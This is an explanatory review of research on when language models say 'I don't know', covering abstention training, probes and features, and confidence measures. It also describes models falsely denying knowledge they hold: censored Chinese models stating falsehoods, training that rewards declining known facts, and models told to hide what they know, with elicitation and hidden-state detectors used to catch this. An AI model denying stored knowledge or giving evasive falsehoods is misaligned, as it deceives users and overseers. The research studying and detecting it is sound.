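In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million weights only on Classical Chinese, the literary language Chinese writers used until the early twentieth century. They gave it no post-training, so it could learn to say "I don't know" only by imitating its training texts.

To see whether the model responded differently to things it had not learned, they measured perplexity, which is high when a text surprises the model:

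perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to each fragment of the text. If it gave every fragment a probability of 10%, the perplexity would be 10. Chen and colleagues wrote 92 prompts about real historical events, 92 about invented ones, and 92 that added an invented act to a real event. In one mixed prompt, the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination, as he really did, and then presents the art of flying. Perplexity averaged 31 for real events, 75 for invented ones and 133 for the mixtures. Each real prompt appeared in full at most once in the training text, so the model was not just reciting them.

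The model's wording did not reflect this difference. The researchers sampled 30 to 50 replies per question and counted phrases such as "not known" and "never heard of". These appeared at a rate of 8.3% for familiar subjects and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones, probably because officials in the old texts often follow court etiquette by writing "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed answer. Chen and colleagues call the difference suggestive, because it comes from seven successive stages of a single training run.

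The study also tested seven older English and Japanese models without post-training, and none hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL, for example, gave the population of Mars as 6.6 billion. But each model faced at most 30 questions in this test, so it could have missed a modest difference. Perplexity here measures how surprising the prompt is, which differs from how unsure the model is of an answer. The study is good evidence that small text predictors can separate familiar from unfamiliar material without hedging accordingly. The largest of these models had only 1.56 billion weights, so the study doesn't establish that much larger ones behave the same way.

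### How Llama 3 learned to decline

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its open models, describes one way to teach a model to decline. The procedure has six steps, and a manual page about `$NEXT` could in principle go through all of them:

1. Take a passage from the pretraining text, such as the manual's entry on `$NEXT`.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times.
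4. Have Llama 3 grade the answers against the passage.
5. Have Llama 3 rate how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to use as a training example.

The informativeness rating matters because a vague reply does less harm than a specific false one. Meta said post-training should teach the model to "know what it knows" instead of adding new facts. Meta's report doesn't measure how much this stage changed the model's behaviour.

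The procedure tests recall, so it can't show whether the model has stored a fact. Every question comes from text in the pretraining data, so the model has had some chance to store each answer. If Llama 3 resembled Gemma 3 27B, whose recall failures outnumbered its encoding failures in WikiProfile, many of the refusals in its training would concern facts it could have supplied if given the right passage. Meta would then have been training the model to say "I don't know" about facts it had stored, although users would still be better off with those refusals than with confident wrong answers.

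The model must also apply what it learns to questions outside the training set. It could learn to decline when an internal signal indicates weak recall, or it could learn what obscure questions tend to look like and decline those. Either approach would do well on the training examples, and the six steps don't favour either.

### Rewards for declining

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used reinforcement learning to teach models to decline to answer. A common reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, as in AA-Omniscience's net score. *TruthRL* (2025) uses this reward to score several replies that the model writes to each question. Training then makes replies that score above the group's average more likely.

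Suppose a model writes eight replies, of which one is right, five are wrong and two decline to answer. The average score is −0.5, so declining scores above average and becomes more common. If five were right and one wrong instead, the average would be +0.5 and declining would become less common. In *TruthRL*'s experiments, a binary reward that treated declining like a wrong answer quickly reduced declining to nearly zero.

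This training can also produce false ignorance, where a model declines to give a fact it can sometimes produce. If a model gets a fact right in three out of eight attempts and wrong in the other five, the training rewards it for declining.

These methods can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, which had rarely declined before, even on questions it got wrong. After training, it declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The reward was 1 for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer, so the model could have earned the maximum reward by declining every question. According to the paper, it didn't because keeping its confident right answers and declining when unsure was the smallest change to its original behaviour.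 The result therefore depends on both the reward and how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour.

*KARL* (2026) reports that the three-way reward can also fail, because a model may decline so often early in training that it never recovers. Once the model declines in every reply in a group, all the replies score zero, and comparing them doesn't push the model to start answering again. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) explains this collapse mathematically and proposes a fix similar to an earlier method that separately rewards correct answers and accurate statements of confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) uses the kind of stated threshold that Kalai and colleagues wanted for benchmarks, and reports competitive calibration with little loss of general ability.

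### How a familiar name can suppress a disclaimer

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence about what triggers a refusal inside a model. It studies Google's Gemma 2 models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers can often tell what a feature responds to by looking at the text that activates it.

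Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for features that were active on one group but not the other across all four types of entity. One feature responds to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features distinguish the real film *12 Angry Men* from the invented *20 Angry Men*.

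To test whether these features affect refusals, the researchers changed them in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown entities of each type.

| Change to the model | Effect on refusals |
|---|---|
| Strengthen the "unknown" feature | The model declines almost every question |
| Strengthen the "known" feature | The model declines slightly less often |
| Remove the "unknown" feature's direction from the weights | The model declines much less often |

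Strengthening the "unknown" feature also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

These features were already present in the base model, before assistant training. Post-training therefore seems to have linked an existing familiarity signal to the words "I don't know", which would fit the Classical Chinese results. The "unknown" feature also weakened later layers' attention to the name, including in the parts that normally retrieve facts about it. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar may recall less about it as well as decline to answer more often.

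Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises related work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The model declines to answer factual questions by default, and features for known entities suppress this default. Claude at first declined to answer a question about Michael Batkin, a made-up person. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude began to hallucinate when the researchers added internal signals of familiarity.

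The same failure can happen without intervention. If Claude recognises a name but can't recall the requested fact, the recognition may still suppress the disclaimer and leave the model to guess. When the researchers asked for a paper by the AI scientist Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one he didn't write. This explanation of how such errors can arise comes mainly from tracing individual prompts, so it doesn't show how common they are.

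The evidence is weaker for Gemma 2, which Kazei describes as another model that declines by default. Strengthening the "known" feature barely reduced Gemma's refusals, while removing the "unknown" one reduced them a lot. This suggests that unfamiliar names trigger refusals, more than that familiar names suppress a default refusal. In Kazei's own tests, Gemma 2 2B declined at most a handful of questions from PopQA and another trivia set, TriviaQA.

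The features might affect questions about an obscure dialect of a well-known language. Rocky Mountain BASIC, for example, is a dialect that Hewlett-Packard made for controlling laboratory instruments. Most models will have seen the word "BASIC" many times. If that familiarity suppresses the disclaimer, a model is likely to answer a question about the dialect with a rule from ordinary BASIC. A question that uses only an unfamiliar name should get more disclaimers, so asking about "the MIIS version of MUMPS" may produce more hallucinations than asking about "MIIS". These are predictions, since neither study tested programming languages.

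Recognising a name also differs from recalling a fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately for features that predict wrong answers in an older model, Gemma 2B. The best one, measured before the model began its answer, separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73. It also responds to text about missing information, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The feature therefore gives some indication that an answer might be wrong, but it is far from reliable, and it was tested only on questions that the model answered.

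### ConfabQA: refusals that follow a date

Many tests of stated ignorance compare easy questions with questions about events after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. A model could do well on such a test by declining whenever a question mentions a recent year. Kazei built ConfabQA to expose this problem by adding older facts that small models often get wrong. (The name comes from "confabulation", Kazei's preferred word for hallucination.) The 784 questions cover science, history, culture and cinema. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B with thinking turned off:

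| Type of question | Questions | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, before the cutoff | 143 | 89 | 0 | 54 |
| Obscure, before the cutoff | 153 | 51 | 0 | 102 |
| After the cutoff | 488 | 95 | 147 | 246 |

Qwen missed two thirds of the obscure older questions and never declined to answer one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about later events, and nearly all of those questions name a year. Most of the refusals begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Qwen seems to say "I don't know" mainly in response to questions that look recent.

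The "obscure" category contains fairly well-known facts, such as who was the 27th president of the United States and who was chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974. Llama 3.2 3B answered about three quarters of its questions correctly. PopQA is a better test of rare facts. Qwen declined 39 of its 2,264 questions, so it does sometimes decline when a question has no recent date, but very rarely.

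Some of the 147 refusals are also doubtful. One is a false claim that there is no US Treasury secretary as of January 2025, rather than an admission of ignorance. Qwen graded its own replies, and when Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded them with web search, it counted 38 of the 147 as wrong answers. The dates have errors too, since 107 of the "after the cutoff" questions concern events before the benchmark's stated cutoff of September 2024. These problems make the exact counts uncertain, but they don't explain why Qwen declined none of the 296 older questions.

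### Separating the model's state from the wording

Kazei trained probes to predict what Qwen would do from its hidden states just before it began each reply. To check how much the question alone could explain, Kazei compared the probes with the best of four classifiers that never saw the hidden states. One used the question's words and word pairs, and another used simple features such as its length and whether it contained a year. The third added the subject area, and the fourth added both the subject area and the difficulty category.

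| What the classifier predicts | Always choosing the commoner outcome | Best classifier without hidden states | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined or wrong, all such replies | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% |
| Declined or wrong, after the cutoff only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% |
| Right or not, all questions | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Right or not, obscure older questions | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% |

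The hidden states clearly helped predict refusals, even among questions about later events. They added almost nothing to predictions of whether Qwen would answer correctly, and on the obscure questions they predicted this slightly less accurately than the questions' wording did.

The advantage in predicting refusals is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it may seem, because the final hidden state just before a reply largely determines the reply's first word. Kazei translated the probe's refusal direction into the words it makes more likely, and the top ten were all versions of "as". The probe had mostly learned to detect that the model was about to write "As of my knowledge cutoff", which doesn't reveal why the model was about to write it.

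### What the refusal direction controls

Kazei then pushed the hidden state along this direction once, just before the first word. The test used 30 questions that Qwen had answered incorrectly, 30 that it had declined and 30 that it had answered correctly. In this table, the push towards declining was about as large as the hidden state, and the push away from declining was slightly larger.

| Original reply | After a push away from declining | After a push towards declining |
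|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% declined | 97% opened like a refusal, but only 30% declined |
| Declined | 77% wrong, 17% still declined | 100% still declined |
| Right | 93% still right | 57% still right, 30% wrong |

Almost all the right answers stayed right when the model's hidden state was pushed away from declining. About half stayed right even when it was pushed towards declining so strongly that every reply opened like a refusal, because the model began with "As of" or something similar and then gave the fact anyway. The direction therefore controls how the reply opens much more than whether the model can give the fact. Forcing the reply to start with "As", without changing the hidden state, had much the same effect and turned 37% of the wrong answers into refusals.

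When pushed away from declining, Qwen correctly answered only about two of the 30 questions it had declined. Most of these questions were about events it had no chance to learn about, so the result doesn't rule out that refusals hide knowledge in other cases. Qwen might know the answer when it declines a question about an old fact, such as the flaw in `$NEXT`, but it gave no refusals of that kind in ConfabQA.

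Llama 3.2 3B would be a better model for that experiment because it declines so many PopQA questions about older facts. Kazei pushed Llama's hidden states only on ConfabQA's later events, and the pushes were too large for Llama's much smaller hidden states. A smaller push on the PopQA questions that Llama declined would show whether it could have recalled the answers.

### Familiarity or cues in the question

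These experiments support two explanations of why a model says "I don't know". The model may be responding to an internal signal that the subject is unfamiliar, or to cues in the question, such as a year or a type of topic.

Qwen's results support the explanation that models respond to cues, and so does a detail from the work on Gemma. Ferrando and colleagues had to leave basketball players out of one analysis because the older Gemma 2B declined almost every question about them. Their dataset included well-known players, so the type of question seems to have mattered more than the player. Hedging also differs greatly between Arabic and English, which shows that something other than knowledge can change how often a model hedges.

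The evidence that familiarity affects when models decline to answer comes mostly from Gemma 2 and Llama. *12 Angry Men* and *20 Angry Men* have the same form and neither title contains a year, so a model must have learned about the film to tell them apart. Changing the features in Gemma 2 that distinguish them also changed how often it declined. Of the ConfabQA questions it didn't answer correctly, Llama 3.2 3B declined nearly all the later ones, as expected of a model that follows dates, but Kazei's figures imply that it also declined about 25 of the 57 older ones.

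PopQA offers a more direct comparison. On a balanced sample of questions that Llama had declined or answered, a classifier using its hidden states identified which ones it had declined with 84.5% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for the best classifier that saw only the question. Hidden states were also about 25 percentage points better than the question's wording at predicting whether Llama would answer correctly, and most of that advantage remained when Kazei left out refusals. The advantage was only 4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B, so Llama's greater size is unlikely to explain its larger advantage.

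Kazei suggests that the factuality stage in Llama 3's training explains the difference, and says that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing comparable. That isn't quite right for Gemma 2, since Ferrando and colleagues quote its technical report as saying that training data encouraging refusals improved factuality. Meta's six steps may still explain the difference, because they matched refusals to Llama's own mistakes, but the models differ in many other ways. A proper test would train one base model with and without that stage.

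Both explanations are probably right, to different degrees in different models. They also overlap, because a name is part of the question and familiarity is the model's response to it. For a programmer, it matters more that even real unfamiliarity may be with M as a whole rather than with the particular fact about `$NEXT`.

### How far small-model results carry

Kazei's models had 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and the largest model Ferrando and colleagues tested had 9 billion. Changing Gemma's features already had weaker effects in the 9B model than in the 2B one. There is evidence of a similar mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but that model is several generations old.

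Today's leading models also often think before they answer. They can try to recall a fact several times and decline if their attempts disagree. Kazei turned thinking off and changed the model's state only once, before the first word, so the experiment can't show how a refusal arises after long thinking. If thinking lets a model check its own recall, its refusals may be more informative than Qwen's.

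The best Refusal Index scores that Pan and colleagues measured suggest that some larger models are fairly good at choosing which questions to refuse. But the index doesn't show whether those models sensed that their recall was weak or noticed which questions looked hard. Scores also varied widely between models, so it is risky to apply a result from one developer's chatbot to another's.

The trigger in Qwen3-1.7B, a recent date, may therefore not work in a frontier model. Testers can still look for triggers in the same way, without access to hidden states. They can ask about the same fact with different cues and see whether the disclaimers change. For example, they can call the language M in one question and MUMPS in another, or add the year of the standard.

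## Censored Chinese models: denials known to be false

When a chatbot says it doesn't know an obscure fact, researchers usually can't tell whether it has stored the answer. Censored Chinese models are useful test cases because developers trained them to deny or avoid certain political facts, such as the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, but the models sometimes state those facts correctly. The correct replies show that the denials don't come from a lack of knowledge.

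According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, chatbots that pass registration with China's internet regulator have probably been censored in two ways, by training in approved values and by keyword filtering. Only the training changes the model's weights, so researchers who download and run an open model can study the effects of that training without the filter.

The usual alternative is to train a model to keep a secret and then try to extract it. But *Did you lie?* (2026) surveyed seven families of open models trained to lie and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. So these models may really not know what they deny knowing.

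### Establishing what the models know

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) mainly studied two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. GPT-5.2 wrote 80 questions on each of 12 sensitive topics. Qwen3-32B answered every question five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate replies, using 90 for the main test. Because the grader gave a refusal 50 points out of 100 and a falsehood close to zero, this selection favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over those it refused, and the results describe the model at its least truthful.

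The reference facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these topics and answered each question 20 times. Other models split its answers into single claims, removed duplicates and checked the remaining claims. For the question of why China detained the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008, one reference fact is that he helped draft Charter 08, a call for democratic reform. Gemini 3 Flash then graded the Qwen models' replies. It identified refusals, scored each reply's honesty from 0 to 100, and noted whether the reply mentioned, omitted or contradicted each reference fact.

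There were two kinds of evidence that the models had stored the facts. First, over ten ordinary replies to each question, Qwen3-32B mentioned 69% of the reference facts and the 8B model mentioned 26%. Second, changes that contained nothing about the censored topics brought out many more facts. For example, the 8B model mentioned 73% after fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on general examples of honesty, from which it could not have learned those facts.

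The accurate account is still in the models' weights, so a denial is no sign that it is missing. This holds even if, as may be the case, the models simply learned both the official account and the foreign one and repeat whichever fits the prompt.

### More falsehoods than refusals

The table shows ordinary replies to the selected questions, including those of three larger Chinese models that the researchers tested later.

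| Model | Refusals | Replies with falsehoods | Average honesty score | Reference facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 6.4% | 36.6% | 42.8 | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.6% | 45.4% | 17.2 | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.1% | 37.6% | 15.3 | 14.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 19.6% | 43.9% | 26.9 | 24.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 19.0% | 43.8% | 27.1 | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 0% | 3.9% | 94.0 | 82.0% |

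The remaining replies ranged from accurate to vague. The reference facts came from GPT-4.1 mini's own replies, which gives it an advantage, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

The exact rates depend on an AI judge. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) found that AI judges flagged political evasion two to three times as often as human raters did.

Every censored model made false statements at least twice as often as it refused, so counting only refusals would miss most of the censorship. Models can also deflect a question, for example by sending the user to official channels. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that four Chinese models did this in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. A chatbot could similarly avoid a question about `$NEXT` by describing arrays in general, and a tester who counted only disclaimers would miss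 it.

### What brought out truthful answers

Casademunt and colleagues tried several kinds of honesty elicitation, which means changing the prompt or the model so that it answers more truthfully. Some of the results:

| Condition | Qwen3-32B: honesty | Qwen3-32B: replies with falsehoods | 8B model: honesty | 8B model: replies with falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
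| With thinking | 42.1 | 36.6% | 14.2 | 44.8% |
| Told to be truthful | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| After 16 unrelated questions and answers | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Continuing a plain text instead of a chat | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| After fine-tuning on general honesty | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |

Thinking made almost no difference, although it helped a good deal with the recall failures in WikiProfile. This is some evidence that trained denials and recall failures need different remedies.

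Telling the 8B model to be truthful doubled its refusals, from 17.6% to 35.4%, but barely raised its honesty score. The unrelated questions and answers worked much better on Qwen3-32B. Random chat also helped noticeably, so the content of the examples seems to have mattered less than their presence. The researchers suggest that a model may stop censoring its answers when earlier conversation fills the prompt. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and was smaller at 32.

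The two prompting methods worked even better on the larger models. After the unrelated exchanges, average honesty rose from 15 to 77 for DeepSeek-R1, from 27 to 75 for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 27 to 51 for Qwen3.5-397B. When the models continued a plain text instead, honesty reached 83 for DeepSeek-R1 and 76 for Qwen3.5-397B. No method removed all the falsehoods.

### Whether a model can tell that its reply was false

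The researchers also asked the censored models to judge their own ordinary replies. In one version, the model saw the question and its reply, with the reply presented as another model's. In the other, it had to say, in the same conversation, whether its last reply contained anything inaccurate or biased. GPT-4.1 mini judged the same replies for comparison.

| Judge | Qwen3-32B: untruthful replies caught | Qwen3-32B: truthful replies wrongly flagged | 8B model: untruthful replies caught | 8B model: truthful replies wrongly flagged |
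|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 99.1% | 6.5% |
| Same model, reply shown as another's | 80.9% | 8.3% | 95.5% | 29.0% |
| Same model, asked directly | 77.6% | 27.0% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

A judge can be scored fairly by averaging the share of untruthful replies it catches and the share of truthful replies it passes, where 50% is chance. Qwen3-32B scored 86% when it judged its own replies as if another model had written them, close to GPT-4.1 mini's 92% on those replies. The 8B model scored 83% on its own replies in the same way, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 96% on them. When asked directly, the 8B model scored only 34%, because it admitted errors more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. These scores leave out replies that were hard to classify, so a judge would probably do worse on the full set.

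This method is much less useful for a plain "I don't know", because a disclaimer about `$NEXT` contains no claim that the model can compare with what it has stored, as it can with a false statement about Tiananmen. The judging prompt also counted a complete evasion as a bad answer, so a model could correctly flag a disclaimer without having stored the missing fact.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined this harder case, in which models denied knowing answers they had already shown they knew. Llama 3.3 70B gave the same reply, "I do not know the answer.", 190 times, of which 78 were false and 112 were honest. No judge could tell these replies apart by their wording, and the researchers' first detectors, which read hidden states, also responded mostly to wording.

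They then built a detector from 60 questions that a model could answer and 60 that nobody could. To hold the wording fixed, they wrote the same denials after both sets, then measured the average difference in the model's hidden states between the two sets. On replies with identical wording, this difference separated false denials from honest ones in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. The two sets of questions also differed in topic and form, so the detector may partly respond to the kind of question.

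Models can also be trained or instructed to hide what they can do, and their output alone doesn't show whether an answer is hidden or missing. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) examined the hidden states of eight models that had been told to contradict what they knew. A readout of these states picked the right option from the list 70–87% of the time for known facts and 28–40% for unknown ones. The readout tests recognition and again requires access to the weights.

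### What a change of format can show

A programmer with only a chat window can still change how a question is asked. Frank found that GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, answered all 32 sensitive prompts accurately in English, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Switching languages added no information about those subjects, so the refusals in Chinese must reflect the model's training rather than a gap in its knowledge.

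The same reasoning applies to technical questions. If a chatbot repeatedly says it doesn't know why `$NEXT` fell out of use, but repeatedly gives the right reason after a few unrelated questions, that suggests its "I don't know" is a trained disclaimer. The change in the prompt has to be neutral, adding nothing about M. Supplying the preceding paragraph of the manual would not be neutral, because it may help the model recall the fact.

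Readers also have to check the answer against a source. When asked what happened to Liu Xiaobo's relatives after he won the Nobel Peace Prize, Qwen3-32B gave several detailed replies under elicitation. Some correctly named his wife as Liu Xia, while others called her Zhang Lili, Wang Jie or Zhao Weigui. A reader who didn't already know her name could not have told from the tone which reply was right. After the unrelated questions and answers, the 8B model mentioned 34% of the reference facts instead of 14%, but its replies contained falsehoods just as often as before.

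A denial that survives every change is only weak evidence of a gap. Let *p* be the chance, before testing, that the model has stored the fact, and *r* the share of stored facts that the tester's formats bring out. If all of them fail, the chance that the fact is stored becomes

*p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

With *p* at 50% and *r* at two thirds, the chance is still 25%. If the formats bring out only a third of stored facts, the chance rises to 40%. Two thirds is plausible for a good method, because over ten replies per question, the unrelated exchanges led the 8B model to mention 50% of the reference facts, about two thirds of the 73% it mentioned after fine-tuning.

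Two researchers wrongly assumed that Kimi K2, another Chinese model, didn't know what had happened to the driver who killed 35 people in Zhuhai in 2024. They gave up asking because it kept replying that there was no official information. When an AI investigator later supplied the opening words of the answer, Kimi K2 completed the sentence with the driver's execution and its date, 20 January 2025. Its earlier replies may have combined censorship with poor recall.

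### Why M is a different case

A developer chooses the subjects of political denials. The facts in Casademunt and colleagues' test are also famous, because the instructions asked for the most widely recognised aspects of each topic. The models' training data probably included many accounts of these facts, but it may have included only one account of the flaw in `$NEXT`, or none, so a change of format can bring out much less.

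Hedging about an old language is also untargeted and usually unintended. Developers probably didn't set out to hide M. The habit more plausibly spreads from ordinary training to decline obscure questions. The model really can't answer many of those questions, so removing the disclaimer will often expose a guess. If removing ten disclaimers about M produces ten answers and only two match the manual, the model falsely claimed ignorance of at most two of the facts.

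## The tip-of-the-tongue experiment: whether self-reported confidence can be trusted

When a chatbot answers a question about `$NEXT`, the programmer can ask how confident it is. A reply such as "about 80%" is called verbal confidence. A researcher who can see the model's output probabilities can also read the probability the model gives to its own answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether that answer is right. Anyone can also ask the question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. These signals often conflict. Verbal confidence is often the least reliable of them, although it is fairly good in some recent models.

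### Two measures from 2022

The case for trust starts with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion weights, mostly without assistant training. The largest model's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The paper also defined two measures of a model's self-knowledge.

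P(True), a measure that *Inside-Out* also used, is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether its answer is right. Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. Adding 20 examples improved them, and on short questions, so did listing several of the model's other attempts. With this help, answers that the largest model rated above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

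P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the model's estimate, made before it answers a question, of the probability that it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each trivia question 30 times and trained an extra output to predict the share of correct answers. They then tested the estimate on new trivia questions and on other tasks. The figures are AUCs for the largest model.

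| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The estimate worked well on the kind of question it was trained on but was often badly calibrated on new tasks, usually because it was too low. It rose when the prompt included a document relevant to the question, as it should.

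Neither measure uses the model's statements about itself. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training a model to state its confidence as a percentage, but set this aside when early experiments showed no major gains. Their results support using a model's probabilities to measure its confidence more than asking it for a percentage.

### What later work changed

P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows an answer, might reflect how hard a question is for any model rather than what this model knows. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each predicted its own successes only slightly better than the other's.

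*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) describes another limit. Ten open models were trained to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic, then tested on topics left out of the training. Their confidence tracked their accuracy on questions close to the training topics, but on more distant ones it tracked how consistently they chose the same answer. M is probably a distant topic for most models, so a model that always confuses `$NEXT` with the `NEXT` of BASIC might be confident in its wrong answer because it gives that answer consistently.

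Token probabilities have their own problem because they depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) had five open models answer questions from four datasets and state a probability for each answer. They then measured the probability each model assigned to the same answer text after different prompts.

| Confidence signal for the same answers | Average AUC |
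|---|---|
| Probability stated by the model | 0.702 |
| Probability of the answer's words after the bare question | 0.568 |
| Probability of the answer's words after the prompt that produced them | 0.757 |

A researcher who used the bare question would conclude that models should state their confidence in words, but one who used the original prompt would conclude the opposite. This helps explain why earlier comparisons disagree. For example, in the five-model averages reported in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), token probabilities and agreement in meaning between answers both beat worded confidence on every dataset.

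Kim and Kang also gave the models answers to rate. The models' stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones given by another model. A programmer who asks a small chatbot to rate two explanations of `$NEXT` may therefore learn very little about which is right.

### Words that models recognise but can't name

People with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it, but they would recognise it and can often guess its first letter. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in six open models, four from Qwen2.5 and two from Llama 3.1. The researchers collected 2,406 dictionary definitions, 1,503 in English and 903 in Chinese, and had a model reword them to make memorised dictionary entries less useful.

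Each model had 21 attempts to name the word for each definition. In one attempt, it always picked the most likely next fragment of text, and in the other 20, it sampled fragments randomly. A word counted as a failure only if none of the attempts contained an acceptable answer.

In the recognition task that followed, the model had to pick the word from four options. The researchers presented the options in four different orders, and the model passed if it was right at least three times. Finally, they told the model the word's first letter, or its first character in Chinese, and gave it more attempts to name the word.

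One definition described the belief that countries should manage their international relations independently, without seeking input from others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times, but when shown a list of options, it picked "unilateralism" in all four orderings of the list. It also answered "unilateralism" in all 20 attempts when told that the word began with *u*. It never produced the word unaided or when given a wrong first letter.

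Xia and colleagues call this example unusually clean, but the pattern was common. The models failed to name 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese words, which were harder by design. Among failures with a clear recognition result, the ratio of recognised to unrecognised words was 11 to 1 in English and about 5 to 1 in Chinese.

Recognition is weak evidence on its own because a model can use the definition to pick the right option without knowing the word. When the researchers replaced the right word with another that roughly fitted, models consistently chose the substitute in 28–41% of cases. Making the wrong options harder to rule out cut the English ratio from 11.2 to 5.7 and the Chinese ratio from 4.9 to 3.2. The first-letter test avoids this problem because it offers no options.

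| Condition after the 21 failures | English words produced at least once | Chinese words produced at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Tried again with no cue | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Right first letter or character | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | 4.8% | 1.3% |

Some words would have turned up with more attempts anyway, so the retry serves as the baseline. Compared with the retry, the right letter raised success by 50 percentage points in English and 30 in Chinese. Thinking step by step without a letter raised success by 31 points in English but only 6 in Chinese, in a comparison with five attempts each.

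The letter might only have indicated which of several good answers the researchers wanted. Three annotators therefore checked the English failures by hand and confirmed that about half the definitions had a single answer. The improvement on those definitions was the same 50 points.

It is less clear how the letter helps. The model may retrieve a word it had linked to the definition, or search for any word beginning with *u* that fits. Xia and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by also giving the first letters of wrong words that fitted the definitions equally well. In English, the models produced the right word 29 points more often than the wrong one, which favours retrieval, but this comparison covered only 44 definitions. In Chinese, there was almost no difference.

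### Why the result doesn't carry over to technical facts

The researchers ran the same tests on 300 facts that weren't about vocabulary: 120 capital cities, 90 products of two-digit numbers and 90 chemical elements. In 303 cases across four models, a model recognised an answer it had failed to give. The right cue brought out the answer in 6 of these cases (2.0%), and a wrong cue did so in 4 (1.3%). For English words that the models recognised but couldn't name, the figures were 63% and 5%.

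Xia and colleagues say the cue should fail when a model can work out the answer from the question, as it can with multiplication but not with words. That explanation doesn't fit capital cities, which a model can't work out from the question either. The pooled result also doesn't show how the cue affected each type of fact. At the least, the 50-point improvement is a finding about words, and there is no good reason to expect it for the rules of M.

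First letters are poor cues for facts about M anyway. `$ORDER` is the only standard M function that begins with O, so a programmer who gives that letter as a hint when asking what replaced `$NEXT` nearly gives away the answer. If the question is why people stopped using `$NEXT`, the answer is an explanation, and its first letter is no help. The preceding passage of the manual is a better cue for facts like that, as in WikiProfile.

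### What the models said about their failures

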